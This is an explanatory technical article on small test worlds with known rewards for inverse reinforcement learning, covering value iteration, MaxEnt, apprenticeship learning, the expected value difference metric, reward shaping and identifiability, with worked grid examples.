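# Gridworld, Objectworld and Binaryworld: small test worlds with known rewards for inverse reinforcement learning

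## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why test it in small worlds?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, given a model of the environment or access to it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, high for situations worth reaching and low for situations worth avoiding. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

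Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to the entry on it at LessWrong, a discussion forum. One motive was to study humans and animals, whose reward functions can't be observed directly. Another was to help machines learn tasks from demonstrations, using the demonstrator's reward as an intermediate step. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell, introduced three algorithms and tested them on simple problems. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as typical uses, because people do both easily but would struggle to write down a reward function for either.

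Much of the testing since then has used small artificial boards whose reward the experimenter wrote. Working through one of them helps show why.

### A board of nine cells

In a simple example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid, and its state is the cell it occupies. At each time step it chooses one of four actions, which are up, down, left and right. With probability 0.7 it moves in the chosen direction, and with probability 0.1 each it moves in one of the other three. A move that would cross the edge leaves the agent where it is. These probabilities are the transitions. The top right corner gives a reward of 1 for each time step the agent spends there, and all other cells give 0. A discount factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward one step ahead is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps ahead by 0.81.

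The states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and reward together form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which gives each state either a single action or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of reward from that state onwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest value possible. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward, as a five by five grid in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows. One cell gives a reward of 10 but has a value below 10, because the agent lands next to an edge where it is likely to collect penalties. Another gives a reward of only 5 but has a value above 5, because it leads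 to a better place.

Value iteration is the standard way to find optimal values when the transitions are known. It begins by setting every value to zero and then sweeps over the board again and again, replacing the value of each state by

V(s) = r(s) + γ · max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where γ is the discount factor and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in s. In words, the new value is the reward here plus the discounted value of wherever the best action is likely to lead.

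On the nine-cell board the first sweep gives the corner a value of 1 and leaves the rest at 0. In the second sweep the agent in the corner can push against the top edge and stay put with probability 0.8 (0.7 for the push itself, 0.1 for a slip against the right edge), so the corner rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.72. Its two neighbours rise to 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. After the third sweep the corner stands at 2.35, its neighbours at 1.14 and the centre at 0.45. Each sweep spreads the effect of the reward one cell further, and after many sweeps the numbers stop changing:

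| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5.43 | 6.40 | 7.68 |
| Centre | 4.72 | 5.46 | 6.40 |
| Bottom | 4.15 | 4.72 | 5.43 |

In each cell, the optimal policy then takes the action with the best expected next value. The procedure needs the full table of transitions and must visit every state in every sweep. This takes very little work on nine cells, and a computer can easily handle the 1,024 cells of a 32 by 32 grid.

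### The same board without its reward

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun give the IRL learner an MDP without its reward, a set of demonstrations and a set of features. Each demonstration is a path, recorded as a list of the states visited and the actions taken. On the nine-cell board, the learner would know the cells, the moves, the slip probabilities and the discount factor, and would see a handful of paths that lead to the top right and stay there. It would then have to propose a reward.

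The natural guess happens to be correct here, but other rewards fit the same paths. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) points out that one of them is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

The learner could answer with a table that holds one number per cell. Such a table is of no use on a different board, and on a large one the demonstrations would leave most of its entries undetermined. Most IRL methods therefore describe each state by features. A feature is a number computed from the state, such as the distance to the nearest red object. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

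r(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

This is a linear reward. The learner has to find one weight per feature instead of one number per state, and the weights carry over to any board with the same features. Abbeel and Ng built their method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) on the assumption that the expert maximises a linear reward whose features are known in advance.

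Whether a reward is linear depends on the features as much as on the reward. Suppose the features for the nine-cell board include an indicator that equals 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. A weight of 1 on that indicator reproduces the true reward. Now suppose the board, the reward and the optimal policy stay the same, but the only feature is the number of steps to that corner, which runs from 0 to 4. A weighted sum, even with a constant added, must change by the same amount with every step. The true reward falls from 1 to 0 at the first step away from the corner and then stays there, so no weight can reproduce it.

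Giving each cell its own indicator feature always makes the reward linear in the features, but this recreates the table of one reward per cell, so nothing learned on one board applies to the next.

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

A learner that assumes flawless demonstrations runs into trouble quickly, since one careless step can rule out the true reward. Human demonstrators take many such steps. The usual remedy is the maximum entropy model (MaxEnt), which describes a demonstrator who prefers better actions without always taking them. Three formulas define it:

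Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum running over the actions a

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing to act in the same imperfect way. V(s) replaces the maximum in ordinary value iteration with a "soft" maximum, which is always somewhat larger than the largest Q but very close to it when one action is much better than the others. The third formula turns these values into action probabilities, and subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The computation proceeds in sweeps, as before.

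The demonstrator's reliability depends on the gaps between the actions' Q-values. If one of four actions has a Q-value 3 higher than each of the others, the demonstrator takes it 87% of the time. If the lead is only 0.1, it takes that action 27% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from random choice. Levine and colleagues describe this as a policy that is more deterministic when the stakes are high. Multiplying the whole reward by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the MaxEnt demonstrator much more consistent, so the scale of the reward also controls how noisy the demonstrations are.

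Gleave and Toyer derive the same formulas from a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, the measure of randomness that gives the method its name. Under this model, every path the world permits has a nonzero probability, so one mistake can't rule out a candidate reward. The model makes the substantive assumption that people's departures from the best action are random mistakes.

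To measure how well a candidate reward fits the demonstrations, the learner runs the soft sweeps and adds up Q(s,a) − V(s) over all observed steps. The total is the log-probability of the observed actions, and the learner adjusts the reward to raise it. With a linear reward, the learner computes the adjustment for each feature by taking the discounted total that the demonstrator collected and subtracting the total that the model predicts under the current weights. If the demonstrator spends more time close to red objects than the model predicts, the weight on closeness to red goes up. After each adjustment, the learner has to solve the MDP again. This linear method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, is also called MaxEnt.

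The 2008 version defines the model over whole paths, making a path's probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. This agrees with the three formulas above when every move succeeds, but can differ from them when moves are noisy. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a long safe route or try a shortcut that may end badly. If one multiplies the path formula by the transition probabilities, a path with a large total reward can receive a high probability even though it depends on unlikely luck, so the modelled demonstrator becomes risk-seeking. The step-by-step formulas avoid this, which matters on boards where moves are noisy. Levine and colleagues mention the path form but compute with the step-by-step one.

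### Why the experimenter writes the reward

To test an IRL method, researchers need a correct answer to compare the learned reward with. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) tested their method both with and without such an answer. The method computes a state's reward from the distance, in a curved space, between the state's features and a learned point. Their first experiment used Objectworld, where the experimenter wrote the true reward and the demonstrations came from it. Because they knew this reward, they could compute the expected value difference (EVD), which is the true value of the optimal policy minus the true value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

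In the second experiment, Rusu and colleagues used 26 paths of visitors walking through a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Nobody had written the visitors' reward, so there was no true value to compute. They simulated walks from the learned reward and measured the distance, on average and at the final point, between these and four real paths they had held back. This tests prediction, and a reward can predict walking routes well without being what the visitors cared about. They also looked for independent support, and found that pairs of exhibits that interacted strongly in the learned reward tended to be pairs that the same visitors approached closely. The finding is interesting, but it compares a reward inferred from movement with another summary of movement.

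Human data sometimes come with a known reward. Levine and colleagues also tested their method on people who drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The task was to go as fast as possible while never exceeding double the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The experimenters had defined the task, so they could score the learned reward against it. This comparison is valid only to the extent that the drivers pursued the task, and it can't be made for people pursuing their own goals.

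A small world gives experimenters further control. Because it can be solved exactly, a bad score reflects the learned reward and not a faulty planner. Experimenters can test whether the learned reward still works on new boards drawn under the same rules (a transfer test), or add distractors, which are features that play no part in the true reward. They can also set the demonstrator's competence more precisely than they could with a real person, such as a museum visitor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere, and sets how many of them each demonstrator knows how to handle.

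Three such worlds recur in the literature:

- A gridworld is a board on which an agent moves one cell at a time, and in the standard IRL versions its true reward is linear in the supplied features.
- Objectworld, which Levine and colleagues introduced in 2011, scatters coloured objects over a grid and bases the reward on a combination of distances to two of the colours, so that the reward is not linear in the supplied features.
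- Binaryworld, from Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, colours every cell red or blue and bases the reward on the number of blue cells in a three by three neighbourhood, which is again not linear in the supplied features.

A typical linear case is the 16 by 16 gridworld in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The board has 64 blocks of two by two cells, each with its own indicator feature, and the true reward gives all but three of these features a negative weight. Objectworld and Binaryworld are deliberately nonlinear. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose experiments hard for linear methods, and they expect MaxEnt to perform about as well as their method where the features already form a linear basis for the reward.

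Benchmarks with the same name can differ in whether their reward is linear. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) reports results on a 10 by 10 "ObjectWorld" in which the demonstrators' rewards are weighted sums of binary colour features, and so linear.

In the usual form of all three worlds, the learner receives the same features that the experimenter used to compute the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the given features in their two test worlds as optimal, and note that features learned from raw input therefore cannot do better there. But they expect hand-made features to lose information with real data such as images.

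## What did the first gridworlds with linear rewards show?

The grid experiments began with a five-by-five board in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The agent starts in the lower left cell and heads for the upper right one, which is absorbing, so the agent stays there once it enters. It moves in the four compass directions, with a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. These details come from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the programmer Shaz-5's online reimplementation of the tests from 2000. Only one cell carries a reward. The learner is given the transition probabilities and the expert's complete policy, which contains far more information than a handful of paths. It has to find 25 rewards, one per cell.

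### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell first worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with a given policy. Let r be the list of unknown rewards, v the list of cell values under the expert's policy, and P* the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes the expert's action in every cell. The value of a cell is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

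v = r + γP*v, which gives v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Each value is therefore a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to cells of higher value:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

With three alternative actions in each of 25 cells, this makes 75 inequalities, all of them linear in r.

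A reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant reward, satisfies all the conditions for the policy to be optimal. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that ruling out such cases does not leave a single possible reward. If some reward makes the policy strictly better than every alternative, then infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale count as one.

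Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that leave a large gap between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all cells. From this sum they subtracted a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. They also capped the size of each reward to keep the gap from growing without limit. The result is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

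A board of two cells shows how much depends on these preferences. Suppose the agent can move left or right, every move succeeds, the discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 0 in the left cell and 1 in the right one. The expert always moves right. All the inequalities then reduce to the statement that the right cell's reward is at least as large as the left cell's. The gap in each cell equals the difference between the two rewards, so the program maximises

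2(r_right − r_left) − λ(|r_right| + |r_left|)

If the cap is 1, any λ below 2 produces a reward of 1 on the right and −1 on the left, while any λ above 2 produces zero in both cells. Apart from the tie at exactly 2, the method recovers the true reward only if the experimenter also rules out negative rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, mention this restriction as an option for users who already know that no reward is negative. The reward of 1 and −1 still gives the same optimal policy as the true reward, because it is the true reward doubled and then lowered by 1.

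### How close the recovered rewards came

On Ng and Russell's grid, a larger λ gave a simpler estimated reward, according to The Gradient. The penalty suits this grid because it favours rewards that are zero in most cells, and the true reward is zero in all but one. But if λ is too large, a reward of zero everywhere becomes an optimal answer. Zhu and colleagues derive the value of λ at which this starts, and in practice they search for a λ just below it.

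Shaz-5 reports that the reward recovered on the five by five grid closely approximated the true one, but gives no figure for how close it was. Zhu and colleagues ran the same optimisation on a 16 by 16 grid, with a fifth action for staying put and a 10% chance of a random move, and supplied the full optimal policy. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means that two rewards differ at most in scale and a random reward would score about 0. The policy computed from the recovered reward agreed with the true optimal policy in 94% of the cells. The inequalities already make the expert's policy optimal for the recovered reward, so the disagreement in the other 6% presumably comes from ties between actions or from rounding. The computation took 1.65 seconds.

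These results depend on the expert's behaviour fitting a single fixed reward. Zhu and colleagues also describe a 48 by 48 grid where an agent moves towards the only rewarded cell, and the reward moves to a new cell each time the agent arrives. If one reward has to explain the whole path, the agent's moves conflict, and the program is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. Splitting the path at each arrival and solving for each piece separately avoids this problem. In their example, the experimenters supplied the times of the splits.

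Ng and Russell also had an algorithm for the harder case in which the learner sees only sampled paths. Shaz-5 describes the test as a continuous version of the small grid. The world is a unit square, and each move covers a distance of 0.2 plus noise. The true reward is 1 inside a small square in the upper right corner and 0 elsewhere, but the learner can only use weighted sums of smooth, bell-shaped features. A finite sum of these features can't drop from 1 to 0 at an edge, so the true reward is not linear in them and the learner can only approximate it. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable.

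### Sixty-four weights for 16,384 cells

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng used a larger board, 128 by 128 cells, and defined the reward as a linear function of the features. They divided the board into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave each region one indicator feature, which equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. All 256 cells in a region therefore have the same reward, so the learner needs 64 weights instead of a separate reward for each of the 16,384 cells.

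They gave each region a 90% chance of a true weight of zero and a 10% chance of a random weight between 0 and 1, so about six regions carried a reward on average. They discarded boards with fewer than two rewarded regions and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. The agent started in a random cell and could choose among four moves, each with a 30% chance of being replaced by a random move. The discount factor was 0.99. The expert followed the optimal policy, and the learner saw only paths sampled from it.

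### Matching the expert without finding the weights

The method rests on feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that a policy is expected to collect:

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … | π ]

For an indicator feature, the feature expectation is the expected discounted number of time steps that the agent spends in the region. On the nine-cell board of the previous section, the only reward is a weight of 1 on the indicator for the top right corner, so the value of 4.15 in the bottom left cell is also the feature expectation of that indicator for an agent that starts there. On the large board, the agent is in exactly one region at every step, so the 64 feature expectations always add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the policy determines how these 100 discounted steps are divided among the regions.

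If the reward is linear, with weights w, the weights can be taken out of the sum, and the true value of a policy is w·μ(π). Now let the learner's policy π have feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, and let the weight vector have a length of at most 1. The difference between the two true values is

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. The learner doesn't need to know w, because a policy that divides its time among the regions much as the expert does will earn almost as much as the expert under every linear reward of that size, including the true one.

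On the nine-cell board, a learner can also behave correctly with the wrong weights. If a second feature equals 1 in the eight cells outside the corner, the true weights are 1 for the corner feature and 0 for the second. A learner that settles on 0.9 and 0.1 has only shrunk the reward and added a constant, so it computes the same optimal policy. It matches the expert's feature expectations exactly and collects the full 4.15 of true value from the bottom left, but it gives a positive reward to eight cells whose true reward is 0. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge in their abstract that the learner may never recover the expert's reward function. Their guarantee concerns performance on the board where the expert acted, and a low expected value difference on that board doesn't show whether the learner has recovered the reward.

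The argument fails if the true reward is not linear in the supplied features. If only one cell of a region carries a reward, two policies can spend equal time in the region but have very different values, because only one of them visits that cell. Abbeel and Ng show that the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest departure from linearity in any state, so a small departure does limited damage.

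### The algorithm and its rivals

The algorithm searches for a matching policy, starting from a random one. In each round, it finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is no more than ε, it stops. Otherwise it solves the MDP for these weights and adds the resulting policy to the set. Finding the weights means solving a quadratic program, as in a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version, which replaces this step with a simple geometric calculation. In 40 runs with the expert's feature expectations known exactly, both versions approached the expert at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

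The method outputs a collection of policies, and the reward weights change from one cycle to the next. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by picking one at random before it starts to move. The mixture can match the expert even though no single set of weights produced it, so the method doesn't necessarily end with one learned reward.

In the main test, Abbeel and Ng varied the number of expert paths from 1 to 100,000 and averaged over 20 boards. They compared their algorithm with three simpler methods:

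- One copied the expert's action in every cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere.
- Another used the same action probabilities throughout a region, set to the frequencies observed there.
- The last always took the action that the expert had chosen most often in the region.

The IRL learner needed only a few paths to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than any other method. Copying the expert worked badly with few paths because they covered only a small part of the grid's 16,384 cells. The two regional methods did better than copying when there were few paths, but they never matched the expert's performance because the best move depends on where in a region the agent is. A version of the IRL learner that was given the locations of the rewarded regions, but not the reward amounts, needed even fewer paths.

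The comparison shows the benefit of learning a compact reward and then planning with it, but does not separate that benefit from the IRL learner's other advantages. The learner had the exact transition probabilities and an exact solver, so it could plan actions in cells the expert had never visited, while the other methods had only the recorded actions. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy in the learner's collection, whereas each of the other methods produced only one.

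The experiment went much better than the theory promised. Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

expert paths are enough to come within ε of the expert's value with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, an ε of 1 (the value can't exceed 100) and a δ of 5%, the formula asks for about ten million paths.

### Linearity belongs to the features

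The reward on this board is linear because Abbeel and Ng defined it over the same regions that they gave the learner as features. The 64 indicators could not have expressed a reward in a single corner cell, like the one on the five by five grid, because each weight applies to all 256 cells of a region. If the true reward were 1 in that cell and 0 in the rest of the region, the weight with the smallest maximum error would be 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in every cell.

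Giving each cell its own indicator feature removes the problem, because any reward that depends only on the state is then linear in the features. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this on an N by N grid with N² features and a single reward of 1 in the upper right corner. Abbeel and Ng note that, in the extreme case, a separate feature for each state-action pair allows fully general rewards.

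On the 128 by 128 board, however, the learner would then have to estimate 16,384 weights, and the formula above would require more than four billion paths. The weights would also be useless on any other board. Region indicators let the learner generalise from one cell to its neighbours in the same region, but they too record only position, so they don't carry over to a new layout. To carry over, features have to describe what a cell contains or what lies near it.

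In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), which first appeared in 2007, Neu and Szepesvári tested linear rewards without indicator features. They gave each cell of a 10 by 10 grid five more or less random numbers as features and drew the true weights between −1 and 1. They also replaced the features with linear combinations of them, which keeps the true reward linear. In another test they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, because they argued that features can't be relied on to express the reward exactly in practice.

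### The same design in later studies

*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a smaller version of Abbeel and Ng's gridworld. The study appears to date from about 2015. Its copyright line reads 2026, but the newest work it cites is from 2013. Its 16 by 16 grid, the linear example from the previous section, also has 64 regions. A move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the agent makes a different move. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's reward, the true reward is not sparse, since nearly all its weights are negative.

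The study tests whether a learner with a single expert path can benefit from 20 further paths of unknown quality. It adds a penalty to MaxEnt whenever two paths with similar feature totals receive very different rewards. On a simulated highway, this method did better than plain MaxEnt once at least 15% of the extra paths were generated using the expert's reward. If none were, it did somewhat worse than plain MaxEnt. The results on the grid were largely similar. Both the similarity measure and the reward use the 64 indicators, so the extra paths help a learner that already has the right features for the grid.

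This study also had to put a limit of 500 on the weights. If the expert often visits one region and never enters another, MaxEnt can keep improving its fit indefinitely by pushing the two weights further apart. The size of a learned weight may therefore reflect the limit and the number of iterations more than the strength of the expert's preference.

Small grids are still used to study new questions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) again uses a five by five board, but makes one reward random. The agent starts at the centre of the left edge and can go to either of two goals on the right. The reward at the upper right goal has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while the lower right goal is reliable. A risk-averse demonstrator chose the reliable goal in 9 of 10 paths. The method located both goals from these paths and detected the high variance at the upper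 one. A Bayesian IRL method found the mean rewards reasonably well, apart from a false peak in the lower left, but missed the variance.

Wu and colleagues mention no supplied features for this grid. One indicator feature per cell could represent the mean reward, but representing the variance would require a second set of weights. The recovered variance also depends on the assumption that the demonstrator avoids risk, because a risk-neutral agent would avoid the upper goal just as often if that goal's mean reward were low enough. Wu and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to find a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations under their modelling choices.

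## Does a low expected value difference mean that the true reward was found?

The expected value difference (EVD) measures how much true reward an agent loses by planning with the learned reward. Levine and colleagues used it in 2011 to compare IRL methods. An EVD of zero means that the agent loses no true reward, but an agent can behave perfectly with the wrong reward, as in the nine-cell board example.

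### How to compute the score

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and let π and π̂ be the policies that are optimal for each. Then

EVD(r̂) = E[ V^π(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀) ]

Both values on the right use the true reward, and the average runs over the cells s₀ where the agent may start. The computation has three steps:

1. Solve the MDP with the learned reward, for example by value iteration, to obtain π̂.
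2. Evaluate π̂ under the true reward by solving the linear equations v = r + γP̂v, where P̂ holds the transition probabilities under π̂.
3. Solve the MDP with the true reward and subtract the values of step 2 from the optimal ones.

The expected value difference can't be negative, since no policy does better than π under the true reward. It is measured in units of the true reward, so scores from papers with different reward scales or discount factors are hard to compare. The learned reward is used only in step 1, so any other reward with the same optimal policy gets the same score.

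### Three cells in a row

In a world of three cells in a row, A, B and C, the agent can move left, move right or stay. Every move succeeds, and a move past either end leaves the agent where it is. The true reward is 0 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent collects the reward of its starting cell immediately, without discounting. The optimal policy is to go to C and stay there. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from C, 0.9 × 10 = 9 from B and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 from A.

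Now suppose the learner returns a reward of 0.99 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C. Under this reward, staying in A is worth 9.9 and walking from A to C is worth 0.99 + 8.1 = 9.09. An agent that starts in A therefore stays there, earns no true reward and loses the 8.1 it would have earned by walking to C. From B, going right is worth 9 and going left is worth 8.91, so the agent correctly goes right, and from C it correctly stays. The EVD is 8.1/3 = 2.7 if the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three cells, and 0 if it never starts in A.

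| Learned reward in A, B, C | Loss from A | Loss from B | Loss from C | EVD, uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.89, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0, 1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 1.01, 0, 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 0 | 5.7 |

A small increase in the learned reward in A, from 0.99 to 1.01, makes the agent in B turn left, and the loss from B, which was 0, rises to 9. A much larger increase, from 0 to 0.89, doesn't affect EVD, because walking to C remains the better plan until the reward in A passes 0.9. EVD changes only when an error becomes large enough to change an action, and the size of the change depends on how much value that action loses.

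A high EVD is therefore much more informative than a low one. When the MDP has been solved exactly, a high EVD proves that the learned reward is wrong in a way that matters on this board. But many different rewards can produce a low EVD, including some that give A almost as high a value as C.

A low score doesn't show that the true reward is linear in the supplied features either. Suppose the only feature is the number of steps to C. As on the nine-cell board, no weight on this feature can reproduce the true reward. But a weight of −1 gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0. With these rewards, the agent goes to C from every cell, so the score is a perfect 0.

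The score can also depend on how the solver breaks ties between actions. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, all actions tie. On the row of three cells, a solver that then moves right would score 0, and one that moves left would score 8.7.

### Why the scored policies are deterministic

For each learned reward, Levine and colleagues scored the optimal deterministic policy, which takes one fixed action in each state, even though a MaxEnt demonstrator chooses actions probabilistically. They considered it unfair to score probabilistic policies because the competing margin-based methods, such as Abbeel and Ng's, don't use the MaxEnt model.

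The reward of 0, 0 and 0.01 in the table is the true reward divided by 100, so it has the same optimal policy. But a MaxEnt agent with the true reward moves from B towards C 74% of the time, while one with the smaller reward does so 34% of the time, barely more than the third expected from random choice. The true value of its policy from B is close to 3 instead of the optimal 9. Margin-based methods fix the scale of their rewards by convention, for example by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1, and a score based on MaxEnt policies would penalise them for that convention.

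The choice is reasonable, but it makes EVD insensitive to errors in the reward's scale. These errors are harmless if the learned reward is only used to plan the best actions, but they matter for predicting how often the demonstrator will make mistakes.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Some changes to a reward never affect an optimal agent. Earlier examples included multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them. Another change, potential shaping, alters the reward much more visibly. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward for a move from s to s′ with

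r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on the starting state, so the agent can't influence it.

In the row of three cells, let Φ be the optimal value of each cell, which is 8.1, 9 and 10. The shaped rewards are then as follows:

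| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.81 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −1.71 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to B | 1 | −0.9 |
| Stay in C | 1 | 0 |

Instead of a reward in C, there is now a reward of 0 for every correct move and a negative reward for every mistake. Someone reading the table would probably describe the agent's goal quite differently, but the two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour.

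Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, so this holds beyond the row. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor. Adding a constant is shaping with the same Φ in every state. An EVD of zero is the right score for equivalent rewards, because the differences between them can't matter to an optimal agent in any world with the same states, actions and discount factor.

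The reward of 0.89, 0 and 1 is not equivalent to the true one in this sense, although it also has an EVD of zero. Both rewards lead to the same best policy, but they give different rankings of other policies. Starting in B, an agent could go to A and stay there, or move back and forth between B and C. These plans are worth 0 and 4.74 under the true reward but 8.01 and 4.74 under the learned one, so their order is reversed.

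*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, by shaping, and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, if an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 1 from the reward for the other does not change any policy's expected total. An EVD of zero requires only that the two rewards agree on the single best policy, which is a much weaker condition.

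### How much a noisy demonstrator reveals

A flawless demonstrator only shows which action is best. A MaxEnt demonstrator's action probabilities also show by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of the reward can be recovered if these probabilities and the transitions are known exactly in every state. In the notation of the MaxEnt formulas, their answer is

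r(s,a) = log P(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The equation comes from rearranging log P(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). For any choice of numbers v(s), it gives exactly one reward that produces the observed behaviour and has v as its soft value. Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined.

Counting gives the same result. With three cells and three actions, a reward that may depend on the action consists of nine numbers. The action probabilities give six independent constraints, two per cell, because the three probabilities in a cell must add up to one. This leaves three numbers undetermined. On a 32 by 32 grid with five actions, 1,024 of 5,120 numbers remain undetermined.

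Setting v to zero everywhere is the simplest choice, and it makes the reward for each action the logarithm of its probability. In B, moving right would earn log 0.74 = −0.30 and moving left would earn log 0.07 = −2.7. A learner that returned this reward would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but would have learned nothing about C.

The defect appears when the environment changes. If the left and right actions swapped effects, a demonstrator who wants to reach C would start choosing left. An agent with the logarithmic reward would still choose right 74% of the time, because this reward makes the soft value of every state zero whatever the transitions are. The future never influences its choices, so it behaves the same way in every environment.

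This is consistent with the result that shaping preserves optimal behaviour under all transitions. Cao and colleagues' formula looks like shaping with −v as Φ, but shaping terms depend on the cell where the agent lands. The reward in the formula depends only on the state and action, so it has the old transition probabilities built into it. After the swap, the reward for choosing right in B still includes the term for landing in C, although the agent now lands in A.

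Cao and colleagues also show that the ambiguity can be resolved, up to an added constant, with two policies for the same reward under different discount factors or sufficiently different sets of transitions. The transitions are sufficiently different if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that is consistent with both policies.

The row of three cells meets this condition if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8. To see why, let w be the change in the soft values under the first discount factor and w̃ the change under the second. For the same change in reward to fit both policies,

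w(s) − 0.9 w(s′) = w̃(s) − 0.8 w̃(s′)

must hold for every possible move. Comparing different moves from the same cell shows that the differences in w̃ between cells must be 0.9/0.8 times those in w. Applying the equation to the action of staying put then forces w to be the same in all cells, and this only adds a constant to the reward.

The result is harder to use in practice because it assumes exact policies, and estimated policies contain errors. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors can grow when the equations are poorly conditioned, as they would be with two nearly equal discount factors. The demonstrator's noise level must also be known to determine the scale of the reward.

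### Rewards that depend only on the state

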